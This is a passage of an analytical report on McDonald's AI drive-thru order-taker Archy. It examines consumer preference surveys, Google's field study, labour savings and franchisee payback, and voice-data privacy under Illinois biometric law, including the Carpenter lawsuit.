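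The best-known figures from 2026 come from Metrigy, a research firm that advises businesses on customer service and AI. According to Hong, Metrigy found that about 80 percent of consumers preferred human order-takers to AI agents, and about 22 percent preferred AI agents. Businesses believed that roughly 40 percent of consumers preferred AI agents. The consumer figures add up to 102 percent, so they are either rounded or from different questions.

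Metrigy's own publications describe a survey about customer service in general, not drive-thrus. The firm asked 1,000 demographically representative US respondents about their experiences of contacting companies they do business with (Haaksma, 2026, *Consumer CX Index Q1 2026*). Metrigy (2026) reported that 85 percent preferred human agents, and that 77 percent still did if assured that their problem would be resolved.

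Hong also reports that the preference for AI agents rose by more than four percentage points between the first and second quarters of 2026. A fall from 85 to 80 percent in the preference for humans would match that rise, so the 80 percent figure probably comes from the same general question, asked in the second quarter. If so, respondents were thinking about agents of every kind, including those who handle phone bills and lost parcels.

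Metrigy (2026) surveyed 503 adults in the US and Canada in November 2025 and found that people preferred humans partly for their empathy and ability to understand a problem. They found AI useful for simpler tasks, such as confirming an order or scheduling an appointment. A simple drive-thru order, such as two McDoubles, is closer to these tasks than to disputing a bill.

In YouGov's survey, 55 percent of respondents wanted a person at a drive-thru, while 80 percent in the other survey wanted one in customer service. This difference could come entirely from YouGov's additional options of ordering online and having no preference, rather than from people minding AI less at a drive-thru. Among YouGov respondents who chose either a person or an AI, 93 percent chose the person.

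The four-point increase is slightly more than chance would normally produce between two samples of 1,000, assuming the second was as large as the first. It would also mean that the preference for AI agents rose more in one quarter than in the previous two years. In the November survey, 13 percent preferred AI agents, up from 11.6 percent a year earlier. Metrigy also reports 29.3 percent growth since 2023, but this is relative growth, equivalent to a rise from about 10 to 13 percent. AI improved quickly in 2026, so a real shift is possible, but it will take more than two quarters of data to tell.

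Metrigy surveyed 656 IT and customer service leaders worldwide and found that companies considered AI agents better than people in most areas. For example, 53.6 percent of the IT leaders thought AI handled billing inquiries better, while 77.5 percent of consumers wanted a person for them. Both groups could be right, because customers can want a person even when a machine does the job better. An executive who looks only at the machine's performance will then overestimate how many customers prefer it, which may explain why businesses misjudge what consumers want. Nothing published shows whether McDonald's makes this mistake.

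Other surveys look much more favourable to AI, mostly because they asked different questions. Restaurant Business' *Consumers have mixed feelings about AI in restaurants* reports on a survey of more than 1,000 people by Mood Media, which provides music for stores. Half rated their comfort with ordering from an AI at a fast-food restaurant as 4 or 5 out of 5. In a survey by the market research company MX8 Labs, 61 percent said they would be somewhat or very comfortable giving an order to an AI voice assistant, according to Modern Restaurant Management's *Reshaping the Guest Experience*. A QSRweb article promoting the restaurant software company PAR claimed that 62 percent of consumers would order through a large language model "given the right offer".

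| Survey | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov | Preferred way to order at a drive-thru | 55% a person, 4% an AI |
| Metrigy, first quarter of 2026 | Preferred agent when contacting a company | 85% a person |
| Mood Media | Comfort with ordering from an AI at a fast-food restaurant | 50% comfortable, 14% not at all |
| MX8 Labs | Comfort with giving an order to an AI voice assistant | 61% somewhat or very comfortable |
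| PAR | Willingness to order through a large language model, with the right offer | 62% willing |

The same person could truthfully answer the first two questions less favourably and the rest more favourably. Someone who would rather talk to an employee may still be comfortable with an AI, and happy to use one for a discount. PAR's 62 percent is the least useful of these figures for judging what people think of Archy, because PAR benefits if restaurants buy more software and its question mentions a reward. Respondents may also have taken "ordering through a large language model" to mean using a chatbot on their phone, not talking to a voice at a drive-thru.

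Mood Media's survey is probably the best guide to how many people object strongly. Only 14 percent of respondents were not at all comfortable ordering from an AI, although 30 percent called AI in restaurants an "unwanted evolution". Few were enthusiastic either, with 16 percent excited about AI at the drive-thru and 16 percent calling the technology a "must-have". The article doesn't give a year for the survey, and opinions may have changed since.

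Age makes some difference. In YouGov's poll, 6 percent of people under 35 preferred an AI, compared with 1 percent of those over 55, and the older group was much more likely to find chatbots annoying. However, Maze wrote that young Americans in particular are increasingly sceptical of AI. The two claims are compatible, since a young customer may find it easy to talk to Archy and still worry about what AI will do to the job market.

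An easy way to reach a person would probably reduce the objection more than any other change a restaurant could make at the speaker. Gartner (2026), a research and advisory company, found that 87 percent of customers thought companies that use generative AI for customer service must provide access to a human agent. When it asked customers who were unwilling to deal with AI what might change their minds, the most common answer was the ability to switch to a person if they needed one.

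### How drivers react to an AI they have used

*Conversational AI Agents in Drive-Thrus*, Google's own study, is the most detailed account of how drivers react to an AI order-taker. Three Google employees, de Jong, Min and Lai, visited three restaurants in Ohio and Florida between November 2023 and December 2024. The restaurants belonged to two chains that were testing Google's system. The paper doesn't name the chains, but Wendy's was testing FreshAI in Ohio at the time.

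The researchers listened to orders through headsets, placed some themselves and interviewed 47 customers. Most viewed the AI positively, and many were surprised at how well it worked. Some liked that it answered sooner, because a sensor started it when they pulled up. Others liked having its full attention, which a busy employee couldn't give them. Neither Kempczinski nor Maze mentioned this advantage in hospitality.

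Most customers could easily tell that they were talking to an AI, even though the screen didn't tell them, so their good opinion of it didn't depend on mistaking it for a person. It depended much more on how an employee took over. Customers stayed satisfied if the employee smoothly fixed a misunderstanding or explained that an item was out of stock, but not if they had to repeat the whole order. The screen told them that they could reach an employee at any time, which they valued highly.

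They also changed the way they ordered. Regular customers learned to name one item at a time and pause before the next. De Jong and colleagues suggest that some customers may have left out changes to their food because they didn't trust the AI to get them right, while others may have tested it by asking for things the restaurant didn't sell. An order that left out a change would count as a success in any measure of accuracy, even though a customer who wanted no pickles would still get them.

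The interviews support McDonald's claim that customers can like such a system, but they don't show how many do. The paper gives no percentages and doesn't compare these customers with ones who ordered from an employee. Google had an interest in the result, and some customers may have been polite to the interviewers. However, the researchers also deliberately sought out customers who had trouble with their orders, which probably made the responses less favorable. Mystery shoppers were less impressed in 2025, when only 23 percent of them found the conversation at Wendy's "easy and smooth".

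Some customers also worried that the AI would replace employees, although the general reaction to it was positive.

YouGov's poll also suggests that people who have used AI at a drive-thru are more open to it. Among those who had tried it, 14 percent preferred it, compared with 2 percent of those who hadn't. Overall, 4 percent of respondents preferred it, which implies that about one in six, or roughly 200 people, had tried it. Even with a group that small, the difference is too large to be due to chance. But trying AI may not be the cause, since people who like new technology may be more willing to go to a restaurant that uses it. Even among those who had tried it, 86 percent preferred something else or had no preference.

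### What the satisfaction scores leave open

Tech Times UK reports that McDonald's executives have said customer satisfaction is higher than the national average at the restaurants testing Archy. McDonald's has not published the scores, the questions asked or the number of customers who answered.

The main problem is the comparison with the national average. Suppose the five restaurants scored 84 out of 100 before the test and 82 with Archy, while the national average was 80. Satisfaction would have fallen but still be above average. As with accuracy, it would be more informative to compare the same restaurants with and without Archy.

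The lead could also be very small. In Intouch Insight's 2025 study, 98 percent of mystery shoppers were satisfied at the two best chains and 93 percent at the next best, according to MediaPost. If McDonald's scores are similarly high, a friendly manager or a short queue can put a restaurant a point or two above the average.

The scores may also leave out the customers who disliked Archy most. Restaurants usually survey people who have bought something, so they may miss drivers who give up at the speaker and will certainly miss people who stay away because of the news. A score for the whole visit also includes the food, the price and the person at the window. A customer can be satisfied with all of these and still wish a person had taken the order.

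### Why people may use an AI they say they don't want

People answering a survey can choose a human order-taker without any inconvenience. A hungry driver at the speaker, who may have children in the back and another car behind, would have to leave the queue to find one elsewhere. In YouGov's poll, 53 percent of consumers said they use the drive-thru most or all of the time when they buy fast food. Many of them will probably keep doing so out of habit, whether a person or AI takes the order.

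People can also use a technology without approving of it. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 72 percent of US adults have used at least one major AI tool, up from 50 percent in November 2024, even though many worry about the technology. Katherine Ognyanova, one of the researchers, explained that people take up AI because it helps them or saves them trouble, or because others expect them to. A customer who objects to Archy because of jobs can still order from it without being inconsistent, just as someone who dislikes self-checkouts can use one when no staffed till is open.

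The share of drivers who ask for a person would be a better measure of how many object, because asking takes some effort but doesn't mean giving up the meal. McFranchisee's figures put a rough limit on that share. If Archy completed 90 percent of orders without escalation, at most 10 percent ended with a driver successfully asking for an employee, and that 10 percent must include some orders Archy couldn't handle. This is far below the 55 percent who told YouGov they preferred a person, but McDonald's has not confirmed the 90 percent figure or said whether Archy tells drivers they can ask.

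Customers could also react later by visiting less often. In Mood Media's survey, 24 percent said they would be less likely to visit a chain after a bad experience with its AI, and another 28 percent said they would return but avoid the AI. These answers may overstate what people will do, since saying you would visit less is easier than changing where you eat. But a slow decline in visits would be hard to detect from satisfaction scores, because the remaining customers would be those who mind the AI least.

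McDonald's could measure this directly with a field experiment. A fair test of accuracy would require randomly assigning days to Archy or to employees, and the company could also count how often each group of customers returned over the next few months. It could follow many of them through its loyalty programme, which nearly 220 million people worldwide used in the 90 days before the end of June. It could also tell some drivers at the start that an employee was listening and could step in. De Jong and colleagues recommend studying whether that would make customers more comfortable and their orders more successful. Neither McDonald's nor Google has published an experiment of this kind on drive-thru customers.

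## What would restaurants gain, and what would happen to order-takers?

Archy could eventually save a typical McDonald's at least 50 hours of labour a week, according to Ian Borden, the chief financial officer. At an illustrative wage of $15 an hour, that would be about $39,000 a year. Borden says the company doesn't intend to reduce staffing, but most staff work for franchisees, who will decide what to do with the saved hours. Franchisees also face a large bill for the rest of the NEXT programme, and cutting hours would be one of the quickest ways to help pay it.

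### Where the 50 hours would come from

Accounts of the September investor day differ on whether Archy alone saves the 50 hours a week or several drive-thru tools save them together. Durbin attributes them to Archy alone. McDonald's doesn't seem to have published the calculation, but Archy could plausibly save that much by itself. At the earlier estimate of 1,065 drive-thru orders per restaurant a day, 50 hours a week works out to 24 seconds per order. If the average order feeds two customers, there are half as many orders and the saving is 48 seconds on each. Either is a plausible length for a conversation at the speaker.

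Turning those seconds into a smaller wage bill is harder. A drive-thru open 18 hours a day needs somebody at the speaker for 126 hours a week, and 50 hours is only 40 percent of that. In quiet periods, one employee may take orders, handle payments and pour drinks, so the owner can't send that person home just because Archy takes the orders.

An owner can cut a whole shift mainly at busy times, when one employee only takes orders. Those may be the hours when AI performs worst, as Taco Bell's rethink in 2025 suggested. Handovers to employees also limit the saving. If Archy hands over 10 percent of 1,065 daily orders, employees have to take about 107 a day, or six an hour. That isn't much work, but it comes at unpredictable times, so an employee has to stay within reach of a headset.

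If all of the roughly 13,600 US restaurants used Archy and each saved the typical 50 hours a week, the total would be 680,000 hours a week. That is the work of 17,000 full-time employees, which costs about $530 million a year at $15 an hour. At the five restaurants in the June test, the same saving would be 250 hours a week, or about six full-time jobs.

The $15 is only a round number. At $20 an hour, the minimum that California set for large fast-food chains in 2024, the 50 hours are worth $52,000 a year. Payroll taxes would add to both figures. The owner also has to pay whatever McDonald's or Google charges for Archy, which neither has disclosed. At $15 an hour, a charge above $3,250 a month would cancel the labour saving even if the owner cut all 50 hours.

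### What franchisees would pay and get back

The $8.5 billion that McDonald's announced in September is the company's contribution to the cost of modernising its restaurants, not the full cost. BNN Bloomberg's *McDonald’s outlines US$8.5 billion plan to support franchisees* (2026) describes it as franchisee support and part of a plan to revive growth after several slower quarters. About $5 billion of it is due by 2030. Estrada reports that McDonald's plans $1.5 billion to $2 billion in capital support for the faster rollout, so most of the $5 billion is presumably rent relief, which McDonald's can offer because it is the landlord of most of its franchisees.

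The extra $800,000 per US restaurant pays for much more than Archy, including more visible coffee stations and bigger play areas. Dividing the full amount by Archy's $39,000 a year therefore overstates Archy's payback period, at more than 20 years.

McDonald's expects the whole set of improvements to bring the average US restaurant about $100,000 a year in extra cash flow, which it also describes as a gain of 250 basis points, or 2.5 percentage points. If that percentage is a share of sales, the owner would keep another 2.5 cents of every dollar customers spend, and the two figures match for a restaurant with sales of about $4 million a year.

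At $100,000 a year, the owner would need eight years to recover $800,000. McDonald's estimates a payback period of about four years after its support, which implies that it would cover roughly half the cost, or $400,000 per restaurant. L'Express Franchise's *McDonald's > NEXT* puts the number of franchised US restaurants at roughly 13,500, so this support would cost $5.4 billion of the total $8.5 billion budget, leaving about $3.1 billion for other countries. The US would get nearly two-thirds of the money with about 30 percent of the restaurants, so its actual share of the money may be lower.

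A payback of four years also leaves out interest. If an owner borrows $400,000 at 8 percent and puts the full $100,000 a year towards the loan, repaying it takes about five years. On an $800,000 loan, interest comes to $64,000 in the first year, and repayment takes more than 13 years, compared with eight without interest. The timing of support therefore matters as well as the total. Builders want their money when they finish the kitchen, while rent relief may arrive over several years, and the programme runs until 2036.

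The $100,000 is also a forecast. Borden said the benefits would come after the investments, which McDonald's would phase in. An owner who remodels in stages could pay for the first stage well before seeing the full gain.

### Why franchisees and investors hesitated

About two weeks after the investor day, *McDonald’s navigates pushback over Next initiatives* (Littman, 2026) cited a Bloomberg report that the cost had surprised franchisees. A few days later, IBTimes UK's *McDonald's Franchisees May Push To Cut $800,000 NEXT Upgrade Costs by 20-40%* (2026) reported that a Wall Street analyst expected owners to negotiate. A 20–40% cut would lower the cost to between $480,000 and $640,000, and the payback period before any support to between about five and six and a half years. The article also mentions worries about debt and delayed tours of the prototype restaurant. Owners who haven't seen the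 restaurant will find it hard to judge the return.

Owners were still resisting the upgrades in late November. QSR Web's *McDonald’s franchisees push back against $800K restaurant upgrades* (2026), also citing Bloomberg, reported that they wanted more clarity about the returns before committing and worried that the upgrades would complicate their operations. Together, the upgrades and regular remodelling could cost as much as $1.2 million per restaurant.

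These complaints are about the whole package, so a franchisee could dislike it and still want Archy. McFranchisee, for one, defended Archy in public. But if owners delay the package, they may also delay the kitchen changes and new menu items that are supposed to give former order-takers other work.

Weak sales make owners more cautious. US comparable sales grew 0.8 percent in the second quarter, down from 2.5 percent a year earlier. Fortune (2026) reported that a meal tied to *A Minecraft Movie* had brought in customers in the earlier quarter. For a restaurant with $4 million in annual sales, 0.8 percent growth adds $32,000 a year before food costs. That would repay only a small part of a loan of several hundred thousand dollars.

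Investors also reacted badly. McDonald's shares fell by as much as 6.5 percent during the investor day and closed nearly 5 percent lower, their largest one-day percentage drop since April 2025. Durbin attributed the fall to the cost of the programme. Estrada pointed to concerns about when the benefits would come and whether McDonald's could carry out the plan, while chief executive Chris Kempczinski partly blamed persistent inflation. The fall is poor evidence about Archy, because the order-taker was a small part of the many announcements investors were reacting to.

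Shareholders and franchisees also have partly conflicting interests. Every dollar of rent relief helps a franchisee and costs the company a dollar of income. If franchisees negotiate a better deal, the company will have to pay more or accept a cheaper, less ambitious makeover.

### How much could upselling add?

An AI order-taker can try upselling on every order, while an employee may skip it when the queue is long or the customer sounds annoyed. This consistency is one of the main attractions of AI ordering, but there are few good measurements of its effect on sales. McDonald's has not published Archy's effect on average spending, and the sales results reported for AI ordering at Wendy's and Taco Bell don't separate out the effect of upselling.

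As a rough calculation, suppose employees suggest a $2 item on half of all orders, Archy suggests it on every order, and 5 percent of customers accept. The extra suggestions would add an average of five cents per order, or about $19,000 a year in sales at 1,065 orders a day. If the owner keeps half after paying for ingredients, rent and fees, the gain is less than $10,000, or about a quarter of the value of the 50 hours. The 5 percent acceptance rate is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. At 20 percent, upselling would be worth about as much as the labour.

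Each suggestion also makes ordering take longer. An extra five seconds would cancel almost a quarter of the 21 seconds that AI ordering saved in Intouch Insight's 2025 study. Customers who hear the same question on every visit may learn to say no before it ends.

McDonald's could easily measure the effect by having Archy make the suggestion on a random half of orders and comparing the average bills. Comparing spending before and after Archy arrives would be less reliable because prices also change, and an increase in the same months could raise the average bill even if Archy sold no extra food. Littman reports that McDonald's faces a lawsuit over a price recommendation tool it allegedly used to determine what customers would be willing to pay.

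McDonald's and its franchisees also benefit differently from upselling and labour savings. Franchisees generally pay the company rent and royalties based on their sales, so it takes a share of every extra item Archy sells but no direct share of the wages an owner saves. The company therefore has a stronger reason than its franchisees to want the 50 hours spent on better service, which might increase sales. This may partly explain why Borden talks about hospitality while owners ask about returns.

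### Will owners cut the hours or use them elsewhere?

Borden told investors that employees could use the time for hospitality or for tasks such as hand-breading chicken. McDonald's had similarly described ArchIQ in June as a way to reduce unnecessary work for crews, according to The Washington Times. Jonathan Maze warned that people may see a lost job instead.

Jerry Jacobs, the Wharton sociologist, thinks restaurants could either replace order-takers or give them other work. He told Hong that people tend to assume that if a computer can do a task, the person no longer does it. "That's one possible way of implementing it," he said. "It's not the only way." He said employees could instead greet customers, answer questions and sort out problems that the machine handles badly, though he didn't predict that restaurants would use them this way.

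Hand-breaded chicken is the most concrete alternative because it creates extra kitchen work. According to Durbin, it is on sale at 10,000 restaurants in Asia and a handful near Chicago, where McDonald's says it has improved sales and quality ratings. The company plans to test it in more US markets in 2027. If it spreads, a restaurant could need the 50 hours in the kitchen, and with Archy taking orders, the owner wouldn't have to hire more people. Total staffing might then stay the same, although an order-taker who liked talking to customers would have a quite different job. If the chicken test fails, much of that extra work would disappear.

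Extra hospitality is easier to cut than food preparation. A restaurant can't sell hand-breaded chicken without someone to bread it, but it can run without a second person greeting customers. Owners will keep paying for that person only if they believe the extra service brings customers back. If half of each extra dollar in sales is left after ingredients, rent and fees, 50 hours of hospitality a week must bring in $78,000 a year in extra sales to cover their cost. That is about 2 percent of a $4 million restaurant's sales, which is possible but well above the chain's recent US growth.

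McDonald's has not said whether the $100,000 a year already includes the 50 hours as a saving. If it does, an owner who keeps the employees on will wait longer to recover the investment. The table's figures are based on a wage of $15 an hour and no extra sales from the hours that owners keep.

| Share of the 50 hours that owners cut | Annual gain per restaurant | Payback on $800,000 | Payback on $400,000 | Full-time jobs' worth of hours lost across the US |
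|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | $100,000 | 8 years | 4 years | 17,000 |
| Half | $80,500 | 10 years | 5 years | 8,500 |
| None | $61,000 | 13 years | 6.6 years | 0 |

On these assumptions, the company's four-year estimate holds only if owners cut all the hours. Keeping them all would add more than two and a half years. But if the $100,000 comes only from improvements other than Archy's labour savings, owners could keep everyone and still recover their money on schedule. McDonald's could easily clarify whether the figure includes those savings, and order-takers would learn more about their prospects from that than from any statement of intent.

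The available descriptions of the $100,000 don't settle the question. McDonald's calls the efficiency gain "gross", which suggests that it is measured before any reinvestment, and Borden said that owners could reinvest some of the cash. But QSR Web's *McDonald's commits $8.5B to restaurant modernization* (2026), summarising the company's release, reports that McDonald's expects most of the benefits to improve restaurant profitability over time. Both could be true if an owner kept all 50 hours at $15, which would use $39,000 of the $100,000 and leave most of it, $61,000. At $20 an hour, only $48,000 would be left, less than half.

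Even if owners cut hours, they are unlikely to do it mainly through layoffs, because fast-food restaurants constantly replace workers who leave. QSR Web reported in a headline that McDonald's planned to hire up to 375,000 people in one summer, or about 28 for each US restaurant. At that rate, an owner can cut the equivalent of one and a quarter full-time jobs by hiring slightly fewer people.

Owners can also shorten shifts. If ten part-time employees each lose five hours a week, the restaurant saves 50 hours without cutting a job, but someone who goes from 30 hours to 25 loses a sixth of their pay. A count of employees wouldn't show this loss, so hours worked are a better measure of Archy's effect than the number of jobs.

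Order-takers' hours may fall without anyone deciding to cut them. ArchIQ also draws up staff schedules, and scheduling programs normally assign hours based on expected work. Once Archy takes the orders, ArchIQ could schedule fewer people at the drive-thru unless the owner or manager overrides it. McDonald's has not explained how ArchIQ will treat the hours Archy saves.

### What ordering kiosks can and can't show

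Ordering kiosks are the closest precedent inside McDonald's. The company put them into thousands of US restaurants in the second half of the 2010s, and they took over the job of taking orders from employees at the counter. McDonald's introduced table service around the same time, so some employees who might have worked a till carried food to customers instead. This supports Borden's argument that a restaurant can find other work for people.

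It doesn't show how many hours restaurants saved or kept. McDonald's doesn't seem to have published staffing figures from before and after the kiosks arrived. The summer hiring figure shows that its restaurants still need many workers, but it also reflects how many leave. A restaurant with 45 employees and one with 50 could both hire 28 people in a summer.

National employment figures wouldn't isolate the effect of kiosks either. Delivery and app orders grew in the same years and created new work, such as packing bags for drivers. Wages also rose, which gave owners another reason to schedule fewer hours. Kiosks can't affect the drive-thru, which now brings in about 70 percent of US sales and is where Archy would be used.

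Kiosks also change the work differently from Archy. Several customers can use kiosks at once, so a restaurant can take more orders in the same time and may need more cooks to keep up. Archy still serves one car at a time at each speaker, so it would create more kitchen work only if it brought cars through faster or sold more food per car. Archy could therefore eliminate jobs even if kiosks don't.

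The better test would be weekly hours at the restaurants that already use Archy, separated into order-taking, cooking and service. Payroll and scheduling records should contain most of this data. McDonald's would need to compare those hours with hours at similar restaurants without Archy over the same months, because owners also cut hours when sales are weak, as they have been in 2026.

Order-takers are almost absent from the public discussion. The best-known account of their views comes from McFranchisee, who wrote that employees had been asking for the system. That may well be true, because listening to a headset while handling payments is tiring. But the employees were talking to the person who sets their hours, and a worker can want to stop using the headset without wanting fewer shifts. No union statement about Archy has featured prominently in the coverage. Very few US McDonald's restaurants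 have a union, so at most of them no union contract would require the owner to keep the 50 hours or to ask the staff before cutting them.

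## What happens to customers' voices and order histories?

McFranchisee wrote in June that Archy can respond when a returning customer asks, "Can I get my usual?" To fill that request, Archy has to match the customer to a record of earlier orders. McDonald's keeps such records for members of its loyalty programme, but it has not publicly explained how Archy would find the right one. A code from the app would be enough to identify the customer. Recognising the customer's voice would be much more intrusive, and in Illinois, where the test reportedly takes place, it would be illegal without written consent.

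The feature may also do less than it seems to. ABC News reported only that Archy can respond to the request, and it could do that by asking for a loyalty code. PYMNTS reported that the franchisee's video shows Archy recognising repeat customers by their usual order. The site linked this to loyalty data, but that was its own interpretation.

### How Archy could know who is ordering

| Method | What it needs | What McDonald's has confirmed |
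|---|---|---|
| Loyalty code | An app account with past orders, and a customer who gives the code | It records members' purchases |
| Phone location | The app, with permission to use the phone's location | It uses location to prepare mobile orders |
| Payment card | A card saved in the app and used again at a restaurant | It may add those purchases to the app profile |
| Number plate | A camera and a stored list of plates | Nothing for Archy |
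| Voiceprint | Stored measurements of the customer's voice | Nothing for Archy; it denied that the earlier system made them |

McDonald's has not confirmed that Archy uses any of the five.

The loyalty code is the simplest explanation, because app users can already give one at the speaker to collect points. With phone location, they wouldn't need to give a code. *McDonald's Unifies Data from Nearly 220 Million Loyalty Users* (Stone, 2026) describes Ready on Arrival, a McDonald's system that alerts a restaurant when a customer who ordered in the app is getting close, so that the crew can start cooking. Using the same signal at the speaker would be harder, because the system would have to match each phone to the right car in a queue. An error of a few metres could give a driver the usual order of the person behind.

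Drivers pay after they order, so a payment card can't identify them at the speaker, but it can add purchases to their order history. According to the *McDonald's Global Customer Privacy Statement* (2026), last updated on 1 July, when a customer saves a card in the app, the company may combine their profile with records of restaurant purchases made with the same card. That customer could therefore have a usual order on record even if they never open the app at the drive-thru.

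A number plate identifies a car, so a couple who share a car could get each other's orders. A voiceprint would tell them apart, but it needs enough speech to compare, and "Can I get my usual?" lasts about a second.

### What McDonald's keeps about loyalty members

McDonald's already has far more information than Archy would need to repeat an order. According to Stone, the company tells loyalty members that it may collect data on their purchases, their use of the app and restaurant technology, and their location if location sharing is on. It may also draw conclusions from this data to build a profile. Kempczinski told investors in August that McDonald's was close to having its major markets on one app and loyalty programme, with the data in a single global data store.

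WIRED reported on a California customer who asked McDonald's for his personal data. According to Stone's summary, the file contained a long purchase history and estimates of his future visits, spending and preferences. McDonald's told WIRED that it uses past purchases to make its offers more relevant. Such predictions can also work against a customer, since a company has little reason to give a discount to somebody it expects to buy anyway. If Archy had access to the same profile, it could choose which extra item to suggest to each driver, though McDonald's has not announced that it will do this.

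McDonald's says it uses customer information to train AI models. It has not said that it is putting all its loyalty members' records into one model, although some headlines in August could give that impression.

Customers' control over this data depends partly on where they live. Californians can ask for a copy or for deletion, and McDonald's publishes the results:

| Request from Californians in 2025 | Received | Granted |
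|---|---|---|
| See the data | 207 | 152 (73%) |
| Delete the data | 1,855 | 712 (38%) |
| Stop its sale or sharing | 11,799 | 11,799 (100%) |

McDonald's says it refuses some requests because it can't verify the person's identity, but doesn't say how many it refuses for that reason. Verification could be a particular problem for drive-thru recordings because the company checks requests against details such as a name and email address, which a driver who paid cash and didn't use the app hasn't provided.

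The privacy statement also does not cover franchisees, who run most of the restaurants, and refers customers to the franchisees' own privacy practices. A customer who wants a recording deleted would first have to find out whether McDonald's, the franchisee or a supplier such as Google holds it.

### Recording speech and making a voiceprint

An AI order-taker has to process speech, but it doesn't have to save a recording of the customer's voice or create a voiceprint, which is a set of measurements that can identify the speaker.

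Recognising words and identifying a speaker are harder to tell apart inside the software, because both involve measuring the voice. In a court brief about its earlier voice-ordering system, McDonald's (2023) said the software turned the sound into numbers that summarise it, used the numbers to work out the phonemes, and matched the phonemes to menu items. Identifying the speaker would also have required software built for that purpose, a model of how a known person pronounces each phoneme, and enough speech to compare with it. According to the brief, experts for both sides agreed that the system didn't have all three. McDonald's added that it didn't keep the numbers once it had the phonemes.

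This is one side's argument, and the public copy of the brief is partly blacked out. But the customer's own expert also concluded that the system "did not perform speaker recognition", which makes that part of the account fairly convincing.

The evidence doesn't apply to Archy, which uses different software from a different company. A company can also run speaker recognition on stored recordings years later. This is possible even if a computer inside the restaurant processes the speech, because that computer can save or forward the audio.

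In the California section of its privacy statement, McDonald's reserves the right to use drive-thru audio and video to take orders and to improve its technologies and operations. That would allow it to train a later version of Archy on a misheard order, but it doesn't show that McDonald's has done so. The same section lists the kinds of data the company collected from Californians in the previous year. The list includes audio but not voiceprints or other biometric data (measurements of the body that can identify someone). This is some evidence that McDonald's wasn't making voiceprints in California, but the Archy test is reportedly in another state.

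### What Illinois law requires

Techlicious (2026), citing the television station Fox 10, also places the test in the Chicago area, although Fox 10 and FOX 9 may be relying on the same report. If the test is in the Chicago area, Archy operates under one of the strictest biometric laws in the United States.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008) covers voiceprints, fingerprints and scans of the eye, hand or face. Before a company collects a voiceprint, it must tell the customer in writing why it is collecting it and how long it will keep it, and get the customer's written release, which can be electronic. The company must also publish a schedule for destroying the data within three years of the customer's last visit, and it can't sell the data at all.

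These rules would be awkward at a drive-thru. A new customer would have to read a notice and agree to it before Archy measured their voice, while other cars waited behind. Loyalty members could agree once in the app, which would be the practical place to ask if McDonald's ever wanted to use voiceprints. But a passenger who hadn't agreed might also speak, and the system would have to avoid making their voiceprint.

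A customer can sue without waiting for the state to act. The law allows $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or the customer's actual losses if they are higher, plus legal fees. In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled in a case about White Castle employees' fingerprints that every scan counted as a separate violation. In August 2024 the legislature limited each person to one payment from a company that repeatedly collects the same biometric data from them by the same method.

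For a customer who ordered 50 times, the change cuts the most a company could owe for negligent collection from $50,000 to $1,000. The total still grows with the number of customers, so a company that negligently made voiceprints of 10,000 people could owe $10 million, or $50 million if it acted recklessly. Passing the voiceprints to a supplier without consent is a separate violation and could double the total.

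A federal appeals court ruled in April that the limit also covers cases already in court when it took effect, according to the Illinois State Bar Association's summary, *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company* (2026).

### The lawsuit over the earlier system

Shannon Carpenter sued McDonald's under this law in 2021 after ordering from its earlier AI voice at a restaurant in Lombard, a Chicago suburb. Carpenter claimed that McDonald's collected customers' voiceprints without their consent and used them to interpret orders and recognise returning customers. According to the ruling in *Carpenter v. McDonald's Corporation*, published by FindLaw, the complaint also alleged that McDonald's combined voice recognition with number-plate scanning to identify customers at any restaurant and show them items based on past visits.

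McDonald's replied that its software interpreted speech and didn't identify anyone. It pointed out that the technology's patent, which Carpenter relied on, contained nothing about scanning number plates.

In January 2022 Judge Charles Norgle allowed the main claim, that McDonald's collected voiceprints without consent, to go ahead. He agreed with McDonald's that pitch, accent or age alone can't identify a person. But at that stage he had to assume Carpenter's factual claims were true, and he found it reasonable to infer, "though far from proven", that the system made voiceprints. He dismissed a claim that McDonald's had disclosed the data to others, because Carpenter offered no supporting facts. Two other claims, over the rules on keeping voiceprints and profiting from them, had already gone back to a state court.

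In Norgle's view, collecting a voiceprint that could identify someone is enough to break the law. He also rejected the argument that a company must use the voiceprint for that purpose.

McDonald's asked the court in April 2023 to decide the case without a trial. By then, according to its brief, both sides agreed that it hadn't identified Carpenter during his visits. It also argued that he had consented, partly because a sign at the drive-thru warned of audio and video recording "for service improvement and quality assurance purposes". He had even returned to order from the AI after filing the suit. The consent argument looks weak because the sign, as quoted in the brief, doesn't mention voiceprints or how long McDonald's would keep them, and staying in the queue isn't a written release. But consent would matter only if the system made voiceprints.

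The court never ruled on either point. Shortly after McDonald's filed its request, the two sides agreed to dismiss the suit, according to Jones Day's *McDonald's obtains dismissal after moving for summary judgment on BIPA claims* (2023). Jones Day, which represented McDonald's, gives no terms in its short account and doesn't mention the claims in state court. Carpenter may have dropped a case he expected to lose, or McDonald's may have paid to end it.

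McDonald's could find it harder to make the same defence for Archy. In 2023 the company stressed that its voice-ordering logs contained no customer names or app account numbers. A system that can look up a driver's usual order must somehow link the conversation to a customer record.

A more recent case against Meta, the owner of Facebook, shows why that link could matter. A user claimed that Meta had collected her voiceprint through its audio features. Meta answered that it had never used her recordings to identify her, but Judge Susan Illston refused to end the case before trial. She reasoned that the Illinois law "applies if it could", according to *The Voiceprint You Didn't Mean to Create*, a commentary by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. The user had presented evidence that Meta could connect recordings with accounts. Illston sits in California, so her decision doesn't bind courts in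 Illinois, and it doesn't establish that Meta broke the law. Typing in a loyalty code also doesn't turn a recording into a voiceprint. But a company that stores recordings under customers' names will find it harder to argue that it could never identify the speakers.

### Does Archy have to tell customers it is an AI?

The Illinois biometric law doesn't require companies to tell drivers that the voice taking their order is artificial. A company that makes no voiceprints can comply without disclosing this.

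A Maine law passed in 2025 requires businesses to give clear notice when their use of AI could mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking they are dealing with a person. Utah requires a business that uses generative AI in a consumer transaction to say so if the customer clearly asks. California's older bot law applies to online conversations meant to mislead a customer about the bot's identity to make a sale, so it is a poor fit for a drive-thru speaker.

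If McDonald's expands the test to many states, the easiest way to comply with such rules would be for Archy to introduce itself as an AI in its greeting, which would take a second or two. The introduction would probably surprise few customers, since most of those in Google's drive-thru study recognised the AI without being told.

### Customers who can't easily use the speaker

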